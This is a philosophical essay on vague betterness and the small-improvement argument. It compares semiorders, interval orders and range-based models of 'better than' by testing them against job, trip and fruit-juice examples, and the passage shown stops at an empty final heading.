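# Semiorders, interval orders and fuzzy preference relations as models of vague betterness

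## What do small improvements show about "better than"?

Betterness is the relation "is better than" between options, all relevant respects considered. Standard decision theory assumes that this relation, or the preference that stands in for it, ranks all options from best to worst, with ties between equally good options. Some pairs of options do not seem to fit this ranking. A person with two attractive job offers may judge that neither is better, and may still judge so after one employer raises the salary slightly. If the original offers had been equally good, the raise should have made the improved offer better than the other.

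Philosophers disagree about what causes such cases, and "vague betterness" is a convenient label for them, though some deny that vagueness is involved. Several formal models allow for these cases. In a semiorder, one option is better only if its value exceeds the other's by more than a fixed threshold. In an interval order, each option has a range of values, and one option is better only if its whole range lies above the other's. A multi-utility model uses a set of utility functions, which score the options numerically, and one option is better only if every function ranks it higher. A fuzzy preference relation replaces the yes-or-no judgement with a degree, from 0 to 1, to which one option is better than another. Comparing these four models first requires a clear statement of the judgements they have to fit.

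### The basic orders

Job J scores 10 on one attribute and 4 on another, written (10, 4), and job K scores (4, 10). J+, J++ and J+++ are versions of J with 0.5, 1 and 1.5 added to both scores, and K+ is K with 0.5 added to both. Each addition of 0.5 is a small improvement, meaning that it makes the job clearly but only slightly better.

"Better than" is a strict partial order if nothing is better than itself and if x is better than z whenever x is better than y and y is better than z (transitivity). Such an order need not rank every pair. Under dominance, for example, one job is better than another when it scores at least as high on both attributes and higher on at least one. By that rule J+ is better than J, but neither J nor K is better than the other.

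A complete ranking also requires that, of any two options, either one is better or the two tie, and that ties are transitive. Adding up the scores gives a complete ranking of the jobs, with J and K tied at 14 and J+ ahead of both at 15. Two options are unranked in a model when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good, whatever the reason. The small-improvement argument is a way to tell whether two options tie or are unranked when we know only that neither is better.

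### The argument

Applied to the jobs, it has four premises.

1. J is not better than K, and K is not better than J.
2. J+ is better than J.
3. J+ is not better than K.
4. Whatever is better than one of two equally good things is better than the other.

Suppose J and K were equally good. J+ is better than J, so by premise 4 it would also be better than K, which contradicts premise 3. J and K are therefore not equally good. By premise 1, neither is better than the other, so none of the three familiar relations (better, worse, equally good) holds between them.

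Premise 4 is easy to overlook because it is so natural. If two planks are equally long, any plank longer than one is longer than the other. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, state it as the principle that betterness is transitive across equal goodness. But the argument depends on this premise, as Raleigh shows in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. If premises 1 to 3 are true and one of the three familiar relations always holds (an assumption called completeness), then J and K must be equally good and premise 4 must be false. Raleigh concludes that the argument cannot by itself persuade anyone to give up completeness, since a defender of completeness can give up premise 4 instead.

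That seems right, and it limits what the argument proves about value. It matters less for the choice of a model, because a complete ranking, as defined above, requires both completeness and transitive ties. Premises 1 to 3 therefore exclude it whichever of these properties one drops.

The argument began in the theory of preference. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, and in 1958 Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa brought it into philosophy in 1974. In the passage that Raleigh quotes, de Sousa imagines a woman who is indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so by the axioms of preference she should prefer $1,500 to her virtue by the same margin, but she does not. De Sousa already gives both of Raleigh's responses to the argument.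 He notes that her preferences violate the transitivity of indifference, and then says he would rather call the alternatives incomparable.

Joseph Raz applied the argument to value in 1986, using a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. He called it the "mark of incommensurability" when neither of two options is better and one can be improved without becoming better than the other. Chang named this the "Small-Improvement Argument" in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002).

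### Can anyone know that neither is better?

Donald Regan disputed the first premise. In his view, careers in law and music are so different and so hard to compare that nobody is entitled to judge that neither is better. He thought we can rationally say only that we are uncertain.

Chang answers with a case in which ignorance is a less likely explanation. You taste a cup of coffee, sharp and full-bodied, and a cup of jasmine tea, soothing and fragrant, and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the jasmine would taste better to you than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. You are the authority on how the drinks taste to you, so this is good evidence that the pattern occurs. It is weaker evidence about careers, where nobody has that kind of authority, and Chang allows that a sceptic could accept the pattern for the drinks but for nothing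 else.

She therefore gives a second version that does not depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Take a career X and a very different career Y. Adding enough dollars to X's salary makes it better than Y, and taking enough away makes it worse. Assume that a single extra dollar can never change X from worse than Y to better. Then at some salary there is a version of X, X*, that is neither better nor worse than Y. X* and Y cannot be equally good either. If they were, X* plus fifty cents would be better than Y and X* minus fifty cents would be worse, but the assumption rules this out because those two versions differ by only one dollar.

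The assumption about the dollar looks like the premise of a sorites, the puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, and so no man ever becomes bald. Chang sees the resemblance but argues in the last part of her article that it is misleading. Not everyone agrees, and much of the dispute about what the pattern means depends on whether the resemblance is misleading.

### Explanations on offer

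According to Raz, the ranking has a real gap because the options are not comparable, and more knowledge would not close it. Chang holds that they are on a par, a fourth way of being comparable alongside better, worse and equally good. John Broome and others attribute the pattern to vagueness and say it is indeterminate which of the three familiar relations holds. Regan attributes it to ignorance and says that one of the three does hold, but people fail to see which.

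A hard comparison can also involve both ignorance and vagueness. Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism, and Incomparability*, start from epistemicism, the theory that a vague word has a sharp boundary whose position nobody can know. If epistemicism is true and hard comparisons are borderline cases of vague words, then J is better than K, worse, or exactly as good, but nobody could find out which. Flanigan and Halstead defend this inference but treat both conditions as assumptions.

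Mozart and Michelangelo are Chang's main example of parity. Each is better in some respects of creativity, and neither seems more creative overall. If a small improvement to one would not make him more creative than the other, they are not equally creative either. To show that they are still comparable, Chang imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, and ends with a hopeless one called Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. She argues that a small change in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor just before Talentlessi, and so on back to Michelangelo.

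This step is the most contested part of her case. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, remarks that it comes dangerously close to a sorites if comparability may be vague. He still thinks parity is possible, and develops Joshua Gert's idea that two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either to the other.

An earlier example challenges the idea of a gap without using a line of sculptors. Chang's *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection, describes a philosopher, Eunice, and a near-double who is slightly more proficient technically but writes slightly less clearly. Neither is more talented than the other. An improved Eunice, Eunice+, is slightly better than the original, but it does not follow that she is better than the double. The pattern can therefore arise between two people who are almost the same, and it is hard to believe that such people cannot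 be compared. This is evidence against reading every instance as incomparability, but not against vagueness.

Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, replied to the argument's defenders that it cannot distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that vague comparatives may produce. Gustafsson (2013) agrees that the argument fails because of indeterminacy, but rejects Espinoza's reasoning. He thinks it fails because some of the comparisons in it might be indeterminate, and that the mere possibility of indeterminacy is not enough to defeat it.

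Flanigan and Halstead locate the ambiguity in the wording of the premises. Suppose "better" is vague, and call each admissible way of making it precise a sharpening. According to supervaluationism, a leading theory of vagueness, a sentence is true only if it is true on every sharpening. If J is better than K on some sharpenings but not on others, then "J is not better than K" is neither true nor false, so the argument has a premise that isn't true. But "It is not true that J is better than K" is true. If the negative premises are worded this way, the argument can succeed, but it shows only that none of the three relations determinately holds. This weaker wording suits a comparison of models because it leaves open why none of the relations determinately holds.

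### Five tests

Suppose that each improved version of a job is better than the one before it, that J and K are unranked, and that the following judgements are also correct. We can then use each judgement to test a formal model.

1. A single small improvement leaves the pair unranked: J+ and K are unranked.
2. So does an improvement to either side: J+ is not better than K, and K+ is not better than J.
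3. Several successive improvements still leave the pair unranked: J+ and J++ are both unranked with K.
4. A large enough improvement settles the matter: J+++ is better than K.
5. The case for J seems to grow gradually as its scores rise, with no visible boundary.

Every complete ranking fails Test 1, which restates the small-improvement argument. In the ranking by total score, for instance, the small improvement to J is enough to put J+ above K.

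Test 2 describes the mutual-improvement pattern, which order theorists write as "2+2" because it consists of two ranked pairs (J+ over J, K+ over K) with no ranking across them. The original argument improves only one side, so it does not establish this pattern. But the pattern is hard to reject because the example is symmetric. Exchanging the two attributes turns J into K and J+ into K+. Someone who accepts that J+ is not better than K but thinks K+ is better than J would need a reason to treat the attributes differently.

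The third test concerns how much one item in an unranked pair can improve without becoming better than the other. It is stronger than the first test, since if J+ were better than K, J++ would be too. The literature on the sculptors suggests that this range of improvement is wide. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) arranges the sculptors in a sequence and compares them with Mozart, and for a range of them none of the three familiar relations seems to hold.

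Dominance passes the first three tests but fails test 4. J+++ scores (11.5, 5.5), which is still below K on the second attribute, and J would have to gain 6 points on both attributes before dominance ranked it above K. So an order can leave too many pairs unranked as well as too few. The judgement behind test 4 also appears in Chang's dollar argument, where enough money does make X better than Y. She claims this only for some pairs of very different items, and *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* examines variants of the argument that use huge improvements. Test 4 is a reasonable requirement for two ordinary jobs, but it would be the wrong one for a pair that even a huge improvement leaves unranked.

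Test 5 is about how the change happens, and a yes-or-no relation has trouble with it. Suppose J's scores rise smoothly, and that once a version of J is better than K, a further rise never stops it being better. The improvements large enough to make J better than K then form an unbroken range upwards. An improvement of 1 is not enough and an improvement of 1.5 is, so the range begins at some exact point between them. Such a model can pass test 5 only with an explanation of why nobody can see that point. Epistemicists have an explanation, since they hold that the point exists and is unknowable. Flanigan and Halstead argue that parity and Broome's early account of vagueness have more difficulty. Both avoid a sharp line between "better" and "worse" by putting something in between, but both then need a sharp line between "better" and whatever is in between, which is just as hard to find.

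## Can a single threshold explain why neither option is better?

Perhaps neither J nor K is better because the difference between them is too small to count. A semiorder captures this by putting all options on one scale with a fixed threshold. Luce developed and named semiorders in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), two years before he published his version of the small-improvement argument. He dropped the standard assumption that indifference is transitive, which requires people to detect any difference in utility, however small.

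### Luce's cups of coffee

*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki 2010) quotes Luce's example of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The example uses 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five cubes. Nobody can taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube, so the person is indifferent between any cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, the person would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they prefer the first.

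A threshold reproduces this behaviour. Suppose each cup is worth 0.01 less than the one before, and the person prefers one cup to another only if it is worth more than 0.3 more. The person is then indifferent between cups up to 30 places apart, but prefers the first cup to the thirty-second and all later ones.

The example resembles the sorites. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021), in *Unit representation of semiorders I*, list it alongside the heap of sand and the bald man, and note that Armstrong used a similar example about bread and cheese in 1939. In a semiorder, each cup in the row is indifferent to the next, but the first and last need not be indifferent to each other.

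### The axioms and the two forbidden patterns

Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified Luce's axioms to three. For any options a, b, c and d:

1. a is not better than a.
2. If a is better than b and c is better than d, then a is better than d or c is better than b.
3. If a is better than b and b is better than c, then a is better than d or d is better than c.

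Transitivity follows from the first two axioms. If a is better than b and b is better than d, the second axiom implies that either a is better than d or b is better than itself, which the first axiom rules out.

A threshold model satisfies the second axiom. Suppose a exceeds b, and c exceeds d, each by more than the threshold. These two differences sum to more than twice the threshold. The differences a minus d and c minus b have the same sum, so at least one of them is also greater than the threshold.

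A strict partial order satisfies all three axioms exactly when it contains neither the mutual-improvement pattern, 2+2, nor the pattern called 3+1. The 2+2 pattern conflicts with the second axiom. In the 3+1 pattern, three options form a chain, each better than the next, and a fourth option is unranked relative to all three. This conflicts with the third axiom, which requires the fourth option to be worse than the top of the chain or better than the bottom.

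### From axioms to numbers

Scott and Suppes also proved the converse for finite sets. If a relation on a finite set satisfies the axioms, one can give each option x a number u(x) so that x is better than y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + t, where t is a fixed positive threshold. Any positive t will do, since one can rescale the numbers.

Luce allowed the just noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect, to vary with the level of utility. But the theorem shows that if the order satisfies the axioms and the set is finite, other numbers will represent the same order with a constant threshold. An objection that applies to every constant threshold therefore applies to Luce's variable ones too. It also doesn't matter on a finite set whether "better" requires a difference of more than the threshold or of at least the threshold, since, as Bouyssou and Pirlot note, the numbers can be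 chosen so that no difference equals the threshold exactly.

The axioms do not guarantee a threshold representation when the set of options is infinite. Suppose some options score 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, another scores 1, and a higher score is always better. This order satisfies the axioms, as every complete ranking does. But in a threshold representation, each step up the series would have to add more than t to the value, so after enough steps the value would exceed that of the option that scores 1. A threshold representation of a countably infinite set, one whose members can be listed one after another, therefore also requires that no infinite chain of ever better or ever worse options has one option above the whole chain and another below it. A condition of this kind, known as regularity, is necessary for any Scott-Suppes representation, as *Partial representations of orderings* (2024)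 points out.

Uncountable sets also need order-denseness conditions, which roughly require that a countable selection of options be enough to separate the others. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that for complete rankings and interval orders the countable case is no different from the finite one, which makes these structures easier to handle.

### The two jobs on one scale

Let the threshold be 0.3, and let J have the value 7, K 7.25 and J+ 7.5. J+ exceeds J by 0.5, so it is better than J. K is 0.25 above J and 0.25 below J+, and neither difference reaches the threshold, so the model passes test 1.

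It passes only because K lies between J and J+. K can be at most 0.3 above J and at most 0.3 below J+, so its value must be between 7.2 and 7.3. More generally, K must lie strictly between J and J+ whenever J+ is more than one threshold above J and K is within one threshold of both. If J and K had the same value, J+ would also be more than one threshold above K, and test 1 would fail.

This is awkward, because J and K are mirror images. Each has an average score of 7, so a valuation that treats the two attributes alike gives them the same value. One could give the second attribute slightly more weight, but with a weighted average and the same threshold, K is unranked with both J and J+ only if that attribute has between about 51.7 and 52.5 per cent of the weight. Even then, K+ is better than J, so the model fails test 2.

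The threshold can't vary much either. If it is below 0.25, no value of K is close enough to both J and J+. If it is 0.5 or more, J+ is no longer better than J.

The model also ignores improvements smaller than the threshold. Adding 0.1 to both of J's scores raises its value from 7 to 7.1, but the improved job does not rank above J in the model, although it is better on both attributes. Luce would explain this by saying that the person cannot detect so small a gain. That works for a hundredth of a sugar cube, but anyone can see that a salary is one dollar higher. With a threshold below 0.1, the improved job would rank above J, but K could no longer be unranked with both J and J+. The same threshold has to be small enough to recognise improvements to the same job and large enough to explain why two very different jobs are hard to rank.

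### Why a second improvement is too many

No choice of numbers lets a semiorder pass test 3. J++ is better than J+, and J+ is better than J, so

u(J++) > u(J+) + t > u(J) + 2t.

J++ is therefore more than two thresholds above J. But K is supposed to be unranked with both, so it can be at most one threshold above J and at most one threshold below J++. J++ would then be at most two thresholds above J, which is a contradiction.

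With the numbers used above, J++ has the value 8. K would have to be at most 7.3 to be unranked with J and at least 7.7 to be unranked with J++, so it cannot be unranked with both. If K stays at 7.25, J++ is better than K.

The proof works for any threshold and any spacing of the three versions of J. The three versions form a chain and K is the fourth option in a 3+1 pattern, so the third axiom gives the same result without any numbers. A defender of the model could deny that J++ and K are unranked, and that may be correct for some pairs of jobs. But the model excludes the pattern whatever the options are, including Mozart and the line of sculptors.

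The cups never raise this problem because they differ only in their amount of sugar. If a person is indifferent between one cup and each of two others, those two cannot differ very much in sugar. Two jobs can differ in several ways, and a person can be unsure how to compare K with J while being sure that each improvement to J makes it better.

Test 4 causes no difficulty, since J+++ has the value 8.5 and is better than K. Test 5 is a problem because, as J improves smoothly, it abruptly becomes better than K once its value passes 7.55. Luce intended the boundary to be sharp. Psychologists since Fechner had treated the just noticeable difference statistically, and in the passage that Suzuki quotes, Luce says he wants a "non-statistical analogue" of it.

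### What does "neither better" mean here?

Luce's indifference is a failure to discriminate. In *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, which works out what the axioms imply for consumer demand, Jamison and Lau (1973) also interpret semiorders as describing people who discriminate imperfectly between close choices. This doesn't obviously describe the two jobs. Anyone can tell J from K, and a person who cannot rank them may know every detail of both. Any failure of discrimination must concern how good the jobs are overall, and philosophers dispute whether there is a precise overall value to detect.

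One could instead take the model literally as a theory of equal goodness. On this reading, x is at least as good as y whenever y is not better than x. In a semiorder this relation is complete, meaning that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. J and K are then equally good, and so are K and J+, even though J+ is better than J. This would formalize the response that Raleigh leaves open to defenders of completeness, which is to give up premise 4 of the small-improvement argument.

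John Broome's view of comparatives rules out this reading. He holds that the structure of words like "redder" and "better" is a matter of logic, and that equality in any such respect is transitive. If one scarf is exactly as red as a second, and the second is exactly as red as a third, then the first is exactly as red as the third. Likewise, if J and K were equally good, and K and J+ were equally good, then J and J+ would be equally good, which they are not. In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, Broome therefore distinguishes "neither is better" from "equally good", and points out that two colours may also not seem equally red even though neither seems redder.

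The coffee example does not refute this, because two cups that someone cannot tell apart can still differ slightly in how good they are. This objection is weaker if "better" just means "tastes better to this person", since it is then less clear that a difference nobody can taste is a difference in value. But few people think the value of a career depends in this way on what someone can detect.

A defender of semiorders can reply that indifference means only that there is no clear difference. Scott and Suppes suggest interpretations like this, such as one sound being "definitely higher" in pitch than another, or one object being "noticeably" heavier. If the relation in the model is "clearly better", then J and K can be indifferent without being equally good, so there is no conflict with the transitivity of equality.

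Equal goodness then needs a separate definition, and part of Scott and Suppes's proof suggests one. They call two options perfect substitutes when both compare in the same way with every option in the set. This relation is transitive, and whatever is better than one of two perfect substitutes is also better than the other. J and K are not perfect substitutes, because J+ is better than J but not better than K, so they rightly count as unranked instead of tied. But whether two options count as equally good now depends on which options are in the set. If J and K were the only two, they would be perfect substitutes and so equally good, but adding J+ would change that. The definition is more plausible if the set includes every possible option, not just those on offer.

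The reply also leaves open what the numbers represent. If J is really worth 7, K 7.25 and J+ 7.5, then J+ is better than K, though not clearly better. On this reading, the options have a complete ranking, and the threshold describes how well people can perceive it. (Luce derived a complete ranking from a semiorder.) This is close to Regan's appeal to ignorance. Someone who rejects this reading can say that the numbers are only a convenient representation, since 7.21 would serve for K as well as 7.25. But this does not help with test 3, because the axioms exclude the 3+1 pattern however the numbers are interpreted.

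### Semiorders without limited perception

A semiorder can also be derived from how people choose rather than from what they can perceive. Herbert Simon argued that people often settle for a satisfactory option instead of looking for the best one, which he called satisficing. *Revealed preference and satisficing behavior* (van Rooij 2009) uses this idea to derive "better" from "good". Within any finite set of options, some are clearly good, some are clearly bad and some may be neither. An option can be good in one set and bad in another. One option is better than another if the first is good and the second is bad in the set containing only those two.

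Four constraints on these verdicts make the resulting relation a semiorder:

- No option is both good and bad in the same set.
- If a set contains both a good option and a bad one, so does any larger set that includes it.
- If a set does not contain both, then no larger set makes one of its members good and another bad.
- If one option has a higher verdict than another in some set, it does not have a lower verdict in any other set. (Good is higher than neither, and neither is higher than bad.)

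The fourth constraint excludes the 3+1 pattern. Suppose that K is unranked with J, J+ and J++. To avoid ranking K above or below either version of J in the set of J++, J+ and K, J++ must be good, J+ bad and K neither. For the same reason, in the set of J+, J and K, J+ must be good, J bad and K neither. J+ then has a lower verdict than K in the first set and a higher one in the second, which the constraint forbids.

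But it isn't clear why a satisficer should obey this constraint. J+ is the worse of two versions of J in the first set and the better of two in the second, so a change in the verdict on it seems natural. K is a different kind of job and is hard to rank in either set. The constraint would make sense if all the jobs lay on one scale, but that is the assumption in question.

van Rooij gives a second derivation, which restricts the sets to which "good" applies. A pair between which the agent is indifferent, perhaps because the two are indistinguishable, is not a suitable set of options. This seems reasonable for two adjacent cups of coffee. It is less reasonable for J and K, since those may be exactly the two jobs that the person has to choose between.

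The first derivation can also use a weaker version of the fourth constraint, which prohibits only exact reversals. In an exact reversal, two options exchange verdicts from one set to another. When J+ goes from bad to good and K remains neither good nor bad, they have not exchanged verdicts, so K can be unranked with all three versions of J. Van Rooij shows that the verdicts yield an interval order with this weaker constraint.

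## Does it help to give each option its own range of values?

In an interval order, which van Rooij's weaker constraint yields, each option x has a range of values, from low(x) to high(x), and

x is better than y if and only if low(x) > high(y).

Meetings have the same structure in time. One meeting comes before another only if it ends before the other begins, and overlapping meetings have no order.

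### Dropping the third axiom

Interval orders need only the first two of Scott and Suppes's axioms for semiorders, not the third, which excluded the 3+1 pattern. Rabinowicz cites a 1970 book by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn for the result that, on any countable set, a relation satisfies these two axioms exactly when ranges can represent it. Equivalently, a strict partial order on such a set is an interval order exactly when it does not contain the mutual-improvement pattern.

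The second axiom can also be stated for "not worse than". If a is not worse than b and c is not worse than d, then a is not worse than d or c is not worse than b. In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, Booth and Varzinczak (2026) use this version in a theory of how agents revise their beliefs, in which each possible world has an interval of plausibility.

Semiorders are the special case in which all the ranges have the same length, so every option is treated as equally imprecise. Interval orders in general let one job have a much longer range than another. To get a semiorder with threshold t, let each option's range run from u(x) to u(x) + t. Then low(x) > high(y) means that u(x) > u(y) + t, which is the threshold rule. If t is zero, every range is a single point and the result is a complete ranking.

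### Ranges of permissible preference

The numbers in a range need an interpretation, and Joshua Gert proposed one in a 2004 reply to Chang. He holds that x is better than y if we are rationally required to prefer x to y. But more than one strength of preference for an option is often rationally permissible, and the option's range contains all the permissible strengths. Under his Range Rule, x is better than y when every permissible strength for x exceeds every permissible strength for y.

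Suppose the permissible strengths of preference range from 10 to 40 for x and from 5 to 30 for y. As Rabinowicz explains, a person may then prefer x, with a strength of 30 for x and 10 for y. They may also prefer y, with a strength of 10 for x and 30 for y, or be indifferent, with a strength of 20 for both. If the range for y were 5 to 9, they would have to prefer x. This reasoning assumes that any permissible strength for one option can be combined with any permissible strength for the other. Gert does not state this assumption, but his model relies on it.

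In his main example, Gert compares the itch of poison ivy with the pain of having a tooth filled. A day of itching is better than a week of it, but he suggests that neither is better or worse than the filling. The ranges for the day and the week can be separate while both overlap the range for the filling.

### A long range for K

The same device works for the jobs. Suppose J and its improved versions have short ranges and K has a long one.

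| Job | Range |
|---|---|
| J | 6.9 to 7.1 |
| J+ | 7.4 to 7.6 |
| J++ | 7.9 to 8.1 |
| J+++ | 8.4 to 8.6 |
| K | 6.0 to 8.2 |

Each version of J is better than the one before it. J, J+ and J++ all overlap K, so the model passes tests 1 and 3. J+++ lies entirely above K, so the model passes test 4. Test 5 raises the same difficulty as it does for a semiorder, because J becomes better than K at the exact point where J's lower end passes 8.2.

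Test 3 is now possible because the ranges can differ in length. K must overlap both J and J++, so its range must include all of J+'s range, which lies between them. If all ranges had the same length, none could contain another and extend beyond it at both ends.

But to be better than K, K+ needs a range that starts above 8.2, which also makes it better than J, J+ and J++. So one small improvement to K lifts it above J++, even though two small improvements to J leave it unranked with K. Other numbers would not avoid this kind of result. In any interval order that passes test 3, K's range reaches at least as high as the bottom of J++'s range, which is above the top of J+'s. An improved K must therefore be better than J+, and so better than J.

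Giving J and K the same range would be more natural, since they are mirror images, but it is no better. J+ must lie wholly above J, so it would also lie wholly above K, and the model would fail test 1.

### Two trips and a bonus

No assignment of ranges passes test 2. Rabinowicz proves this with the example of a trip to Australia (A) and a trip to South Africa (S). A+ and S+ are the same trips with a $100 bonus. Each trip is better with the bonus than without it, but A+ is not better than S, and S+ is not better than A. He credits Sven Danielsson, who taught him this in the 1970s and published it in Swedish in the early 1980s.

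Suppose that ranges could represent these judgements. Since A+ is better than A and S+ is better than S,

low(A+) > high(A) and low(S+) > high(S).

One of the two original trips must have an upper end at least as great as the other's. If high(A) is at least as great as high(S), then low(A+) > high(S), so A+ is better than S. If high(S) is at least as great as high(A), then low(S+) > high(A), so S+ is better than A. Either conclusion contradicts a judgement we started with.

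The proof uses only the order of the end points, so it holds however long the ranges are, whatever the numbers measure, and whatever the reason the trips are unranked. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, gives essentially the same argument against Gert, based on the condition that either of two items on a par can improve without becoming better than the other. She adds that this condition arguably holds for incomparable items too, so people who believe in incomparability also need something other than ranges.

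Semiorders are interval orders, so the proof covers them as well. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.3, K+ was better than J, and no other threshold or values would have helped. Letting the ranges differ in length makes the 3+1 pattern possible, but not the mutual-improvement pattern.

Anyone who rejects the judgements about the trips would have to explain, as with the jobs, why the same improvement is decisive on only one side.

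### The same problem for probabilities

Gert supported his use of ranges by comparing them with imprecise probabilities, where a person assigns a proposition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Rabinowicz shows that the objection applies there too. Let P and Q be propositions about unrelated matters, and suppose we don't consider either more probable than the other, or the two equally probable. Let R be the proposition that the next throw of a die will not be a six. P is slightly more probable than P-and-R, and Q is slightly more probable than Q-and-R. But we may not consider P more probable than Q-and-R, or Q more probable than P-and-R. This is the mutual-improvement pattern with "more probable" in place of "better".

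For example, suppose the probability of P is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, and R is independent of P and has a probability of 5/6. Then the probability of P-and-R ranges from 0.25 to 0.5. The two ranges overlap from 0.3 to 0.5, yet P is more probable than P-and-R whatever the probability of P is. A range may still describe well what someone thinks about P alone, but it isn't enough for comparing P with a proposition whose probability depends on P's.

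### What a small bonus should do to a range

Similarly, if the permissible strengths of preference for the plain trip to Australia run from 10 to 30, Rabinowicz suggests that those for the trip with the $100 bonus should run from about 11 to 31. The Range Rule instead requires the new range to start above 30. A small bonus would then have to count for more than the difference between the weakest and strongest permissible preferences for the trip.

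This diagnosis seems right. The range is long because reasonable people can differ about how much they want to see Australia, and a $100 bonus doesn't resolve that disagreement. However much someone wants the trip, they will want it slightly more with the bonus. In a later paper, Rabinowicz calls the interval model too "atomistic" because it gives each option its own range without limiting which strengths of preference for different options can go together.

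The same lack of limits causes a problem for equal goodness. Two different options are equally good only if a person is required to be indifferent between them. But if their ranges contain more than one value, a person may take a high value for the first and a low value for the second, and so prefer the first. The options can therefore be equally good only when both ranges consist of the same single point, which Gert admits is rare.

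Chang objects that this makes it hard for an item even to be as good as itself. Rabinowicz thinks this is a misunderstanding, since nobody can have two different strengths of preference for the same thing at the same time. But his answer does not cover Chang's second version of the objection, which compares an item with an exact duplicate. If two employers offer exactly the same job, the offers should be equally good, however imprecise the job's value is. The Range Rule leaves them unranked unless the job's range is a single point.

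### Comparing both ends

If a bonus moves a range from 10–30 to 11–31, the obvious repair is to compare both ends. By the Weakened Range Rule, which Rabinowicz considers and rejects, x is better than y if and only if

high(x) > high(y) and low(x) > low(y).

Two options are unranked when one range lies inside the other. Chang discusses almost the same rule, but hers allows one of the ends to be level. She proves that it is the only rule based on the relative positions of the ends that satisfies a short list of conditions. These include that betterness must be transitive, that only identical ranges may count as equally good, and that it must be possible to improve either of two items on a par without making it better than the other. So there is little point in looking for a better way to compare the ends.

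With this repair, the model passes the first four tests in the jobs example. Suppose J's range is 6.5 to 7.5, K's is 5.2 to 8.8, and each small improvement raises both ends by 0.5. J+ (7 to 8) and J++ (7.5 to 8.5) still lie inside K's range, while J+++ (8 to 9) extends above it and is better than K. K+ (5.7 to 9.3) still contains J's range, so it is not better than J.

It is still odd that K's range is more than three times as long as J's, since the two jobs differ only in which attribute has the high score. The ranges cannot be the same, because J+ would then be higher than K at both ends, and so better, but nothing about the jobs themselves explains the difference.

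A more serious problem is that separate ranges conflict with Gert's account of "better", on which the better option is the one a person is required to prefer. A strength of 12 is permissible for the trip with the $100 bonus, and a strength of 25 is permissible for the trip without it. If any two permissible strengths can go together, a person is permitted to prefer the trip without the bonus, even though the trip with it is better. To keep Gert's account, we would have to forbid this combination of strengths, and a list of separate ranges gives us no way to do so.

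### Why two ends are not enough for three attributes

The Weakened Range Rule also has a purely formal limit, which depends on an order's dimension. A set of rankings, each of which ranks every pair of options without ties, defines an order in which x is better than y exactly when every ranking places x above y. The dimension of an order is the smallest number of such rankings needed to define it.

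The mutual-improvement pattern has dimension two. From best to worst, one ranking can be J+, J, K+, K and the other can be K+, K, J+, J. Both place J+ above J and K+ above K, but they disagree about every other pair.

Ranges give two rankings of the options, one by lower ends and one by upper ends. Two rankings can also be turned into ranges. With dominance, for example, we can use a job's score on the first attribute as its lower end and its score on the second attribute plus 100 as its upper end. J then runs from 10 to 104 and K from 4 to 110, and each improvement raises both ends. These ranges represent the order correctly, though they are hardly ranges of value in any ordinary sense.

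The Weakened Range Rule can represent orders of dimension one or two but no others, according to a theorem that Dushnik and Miller proved in 1941 and that Rabinowicz takes from Fishburn's 1985 book on interval orders. The original Range Rule has no such limit, since interval orders can have any dimension, but it cannot represent the ordering of the four trips, which has dimension two.

An order of dimension three can have as few as six options. Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, describes one that he found, with Erik Carlson's help, in Fishburn's book. Each option has some amount of each of three good attributes. The table uses 5 as the normal amount and 1 as a small change.

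| Option | First attribute | Second attribute | Third attribute | Better than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 5 | 5 | 5 | x and y |
| x+ | 4 | 5 | 6 | x and u |
| y+ | 5 | 4 | 6 | y and u |
| x | 4 | 5 | 5 | none |
| y | 5 | 4 | 5 | none |
| u | 4 | 4 | 6 | none |

Here, one option is better than another only when they differ in a single attribute. Every other comparison involves a gain in one attribute and a loss in another, and we suppose that nothing settles whether the gain makes up for the loss.

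Chang gives a more familiar example with the same structure. Apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in taste. A mixture of any two may taste better than either alone, but not better than the third, which tastes rather different.

Her argument shows why comparing the ends cannot work. Suppose x, y and u have ranges. Pick the option with the highest upper end and the option with the highest lower end. (If one option has both, add either of the others.) Anything better than both of the options picked has a higher upper end and a higher lower end than the remaining option too, so it is better than all three. Chang calls this consequence "pair dictatorship", because one pair decides what happens to the third option. In the table, however, every pair has a counterexample:

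- z is better than x and y, but not better than u.
- x+ is better than x and u, but not better than y.
- y+ is better than y and u, but not better than x.

So no assignment of ranges fits the six options. Three rankings do define the order, for instance these, from best to worst:

1. x+, z, x, y+, u, y
2. y+, z, y, x+, u, x
3. x+, y+, u, z, x, y

Two rankings would not be enough, because we could then use them as lower and upper ends. The order therefore has dimension three.

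This problem didn't arise with the jobs because each has only two scores. If we also scored them on location, six versions of a job could have exactly the structure in the table. Most real choices between jobs involve at least three attributes.

### What can a defender of ranges still claim?

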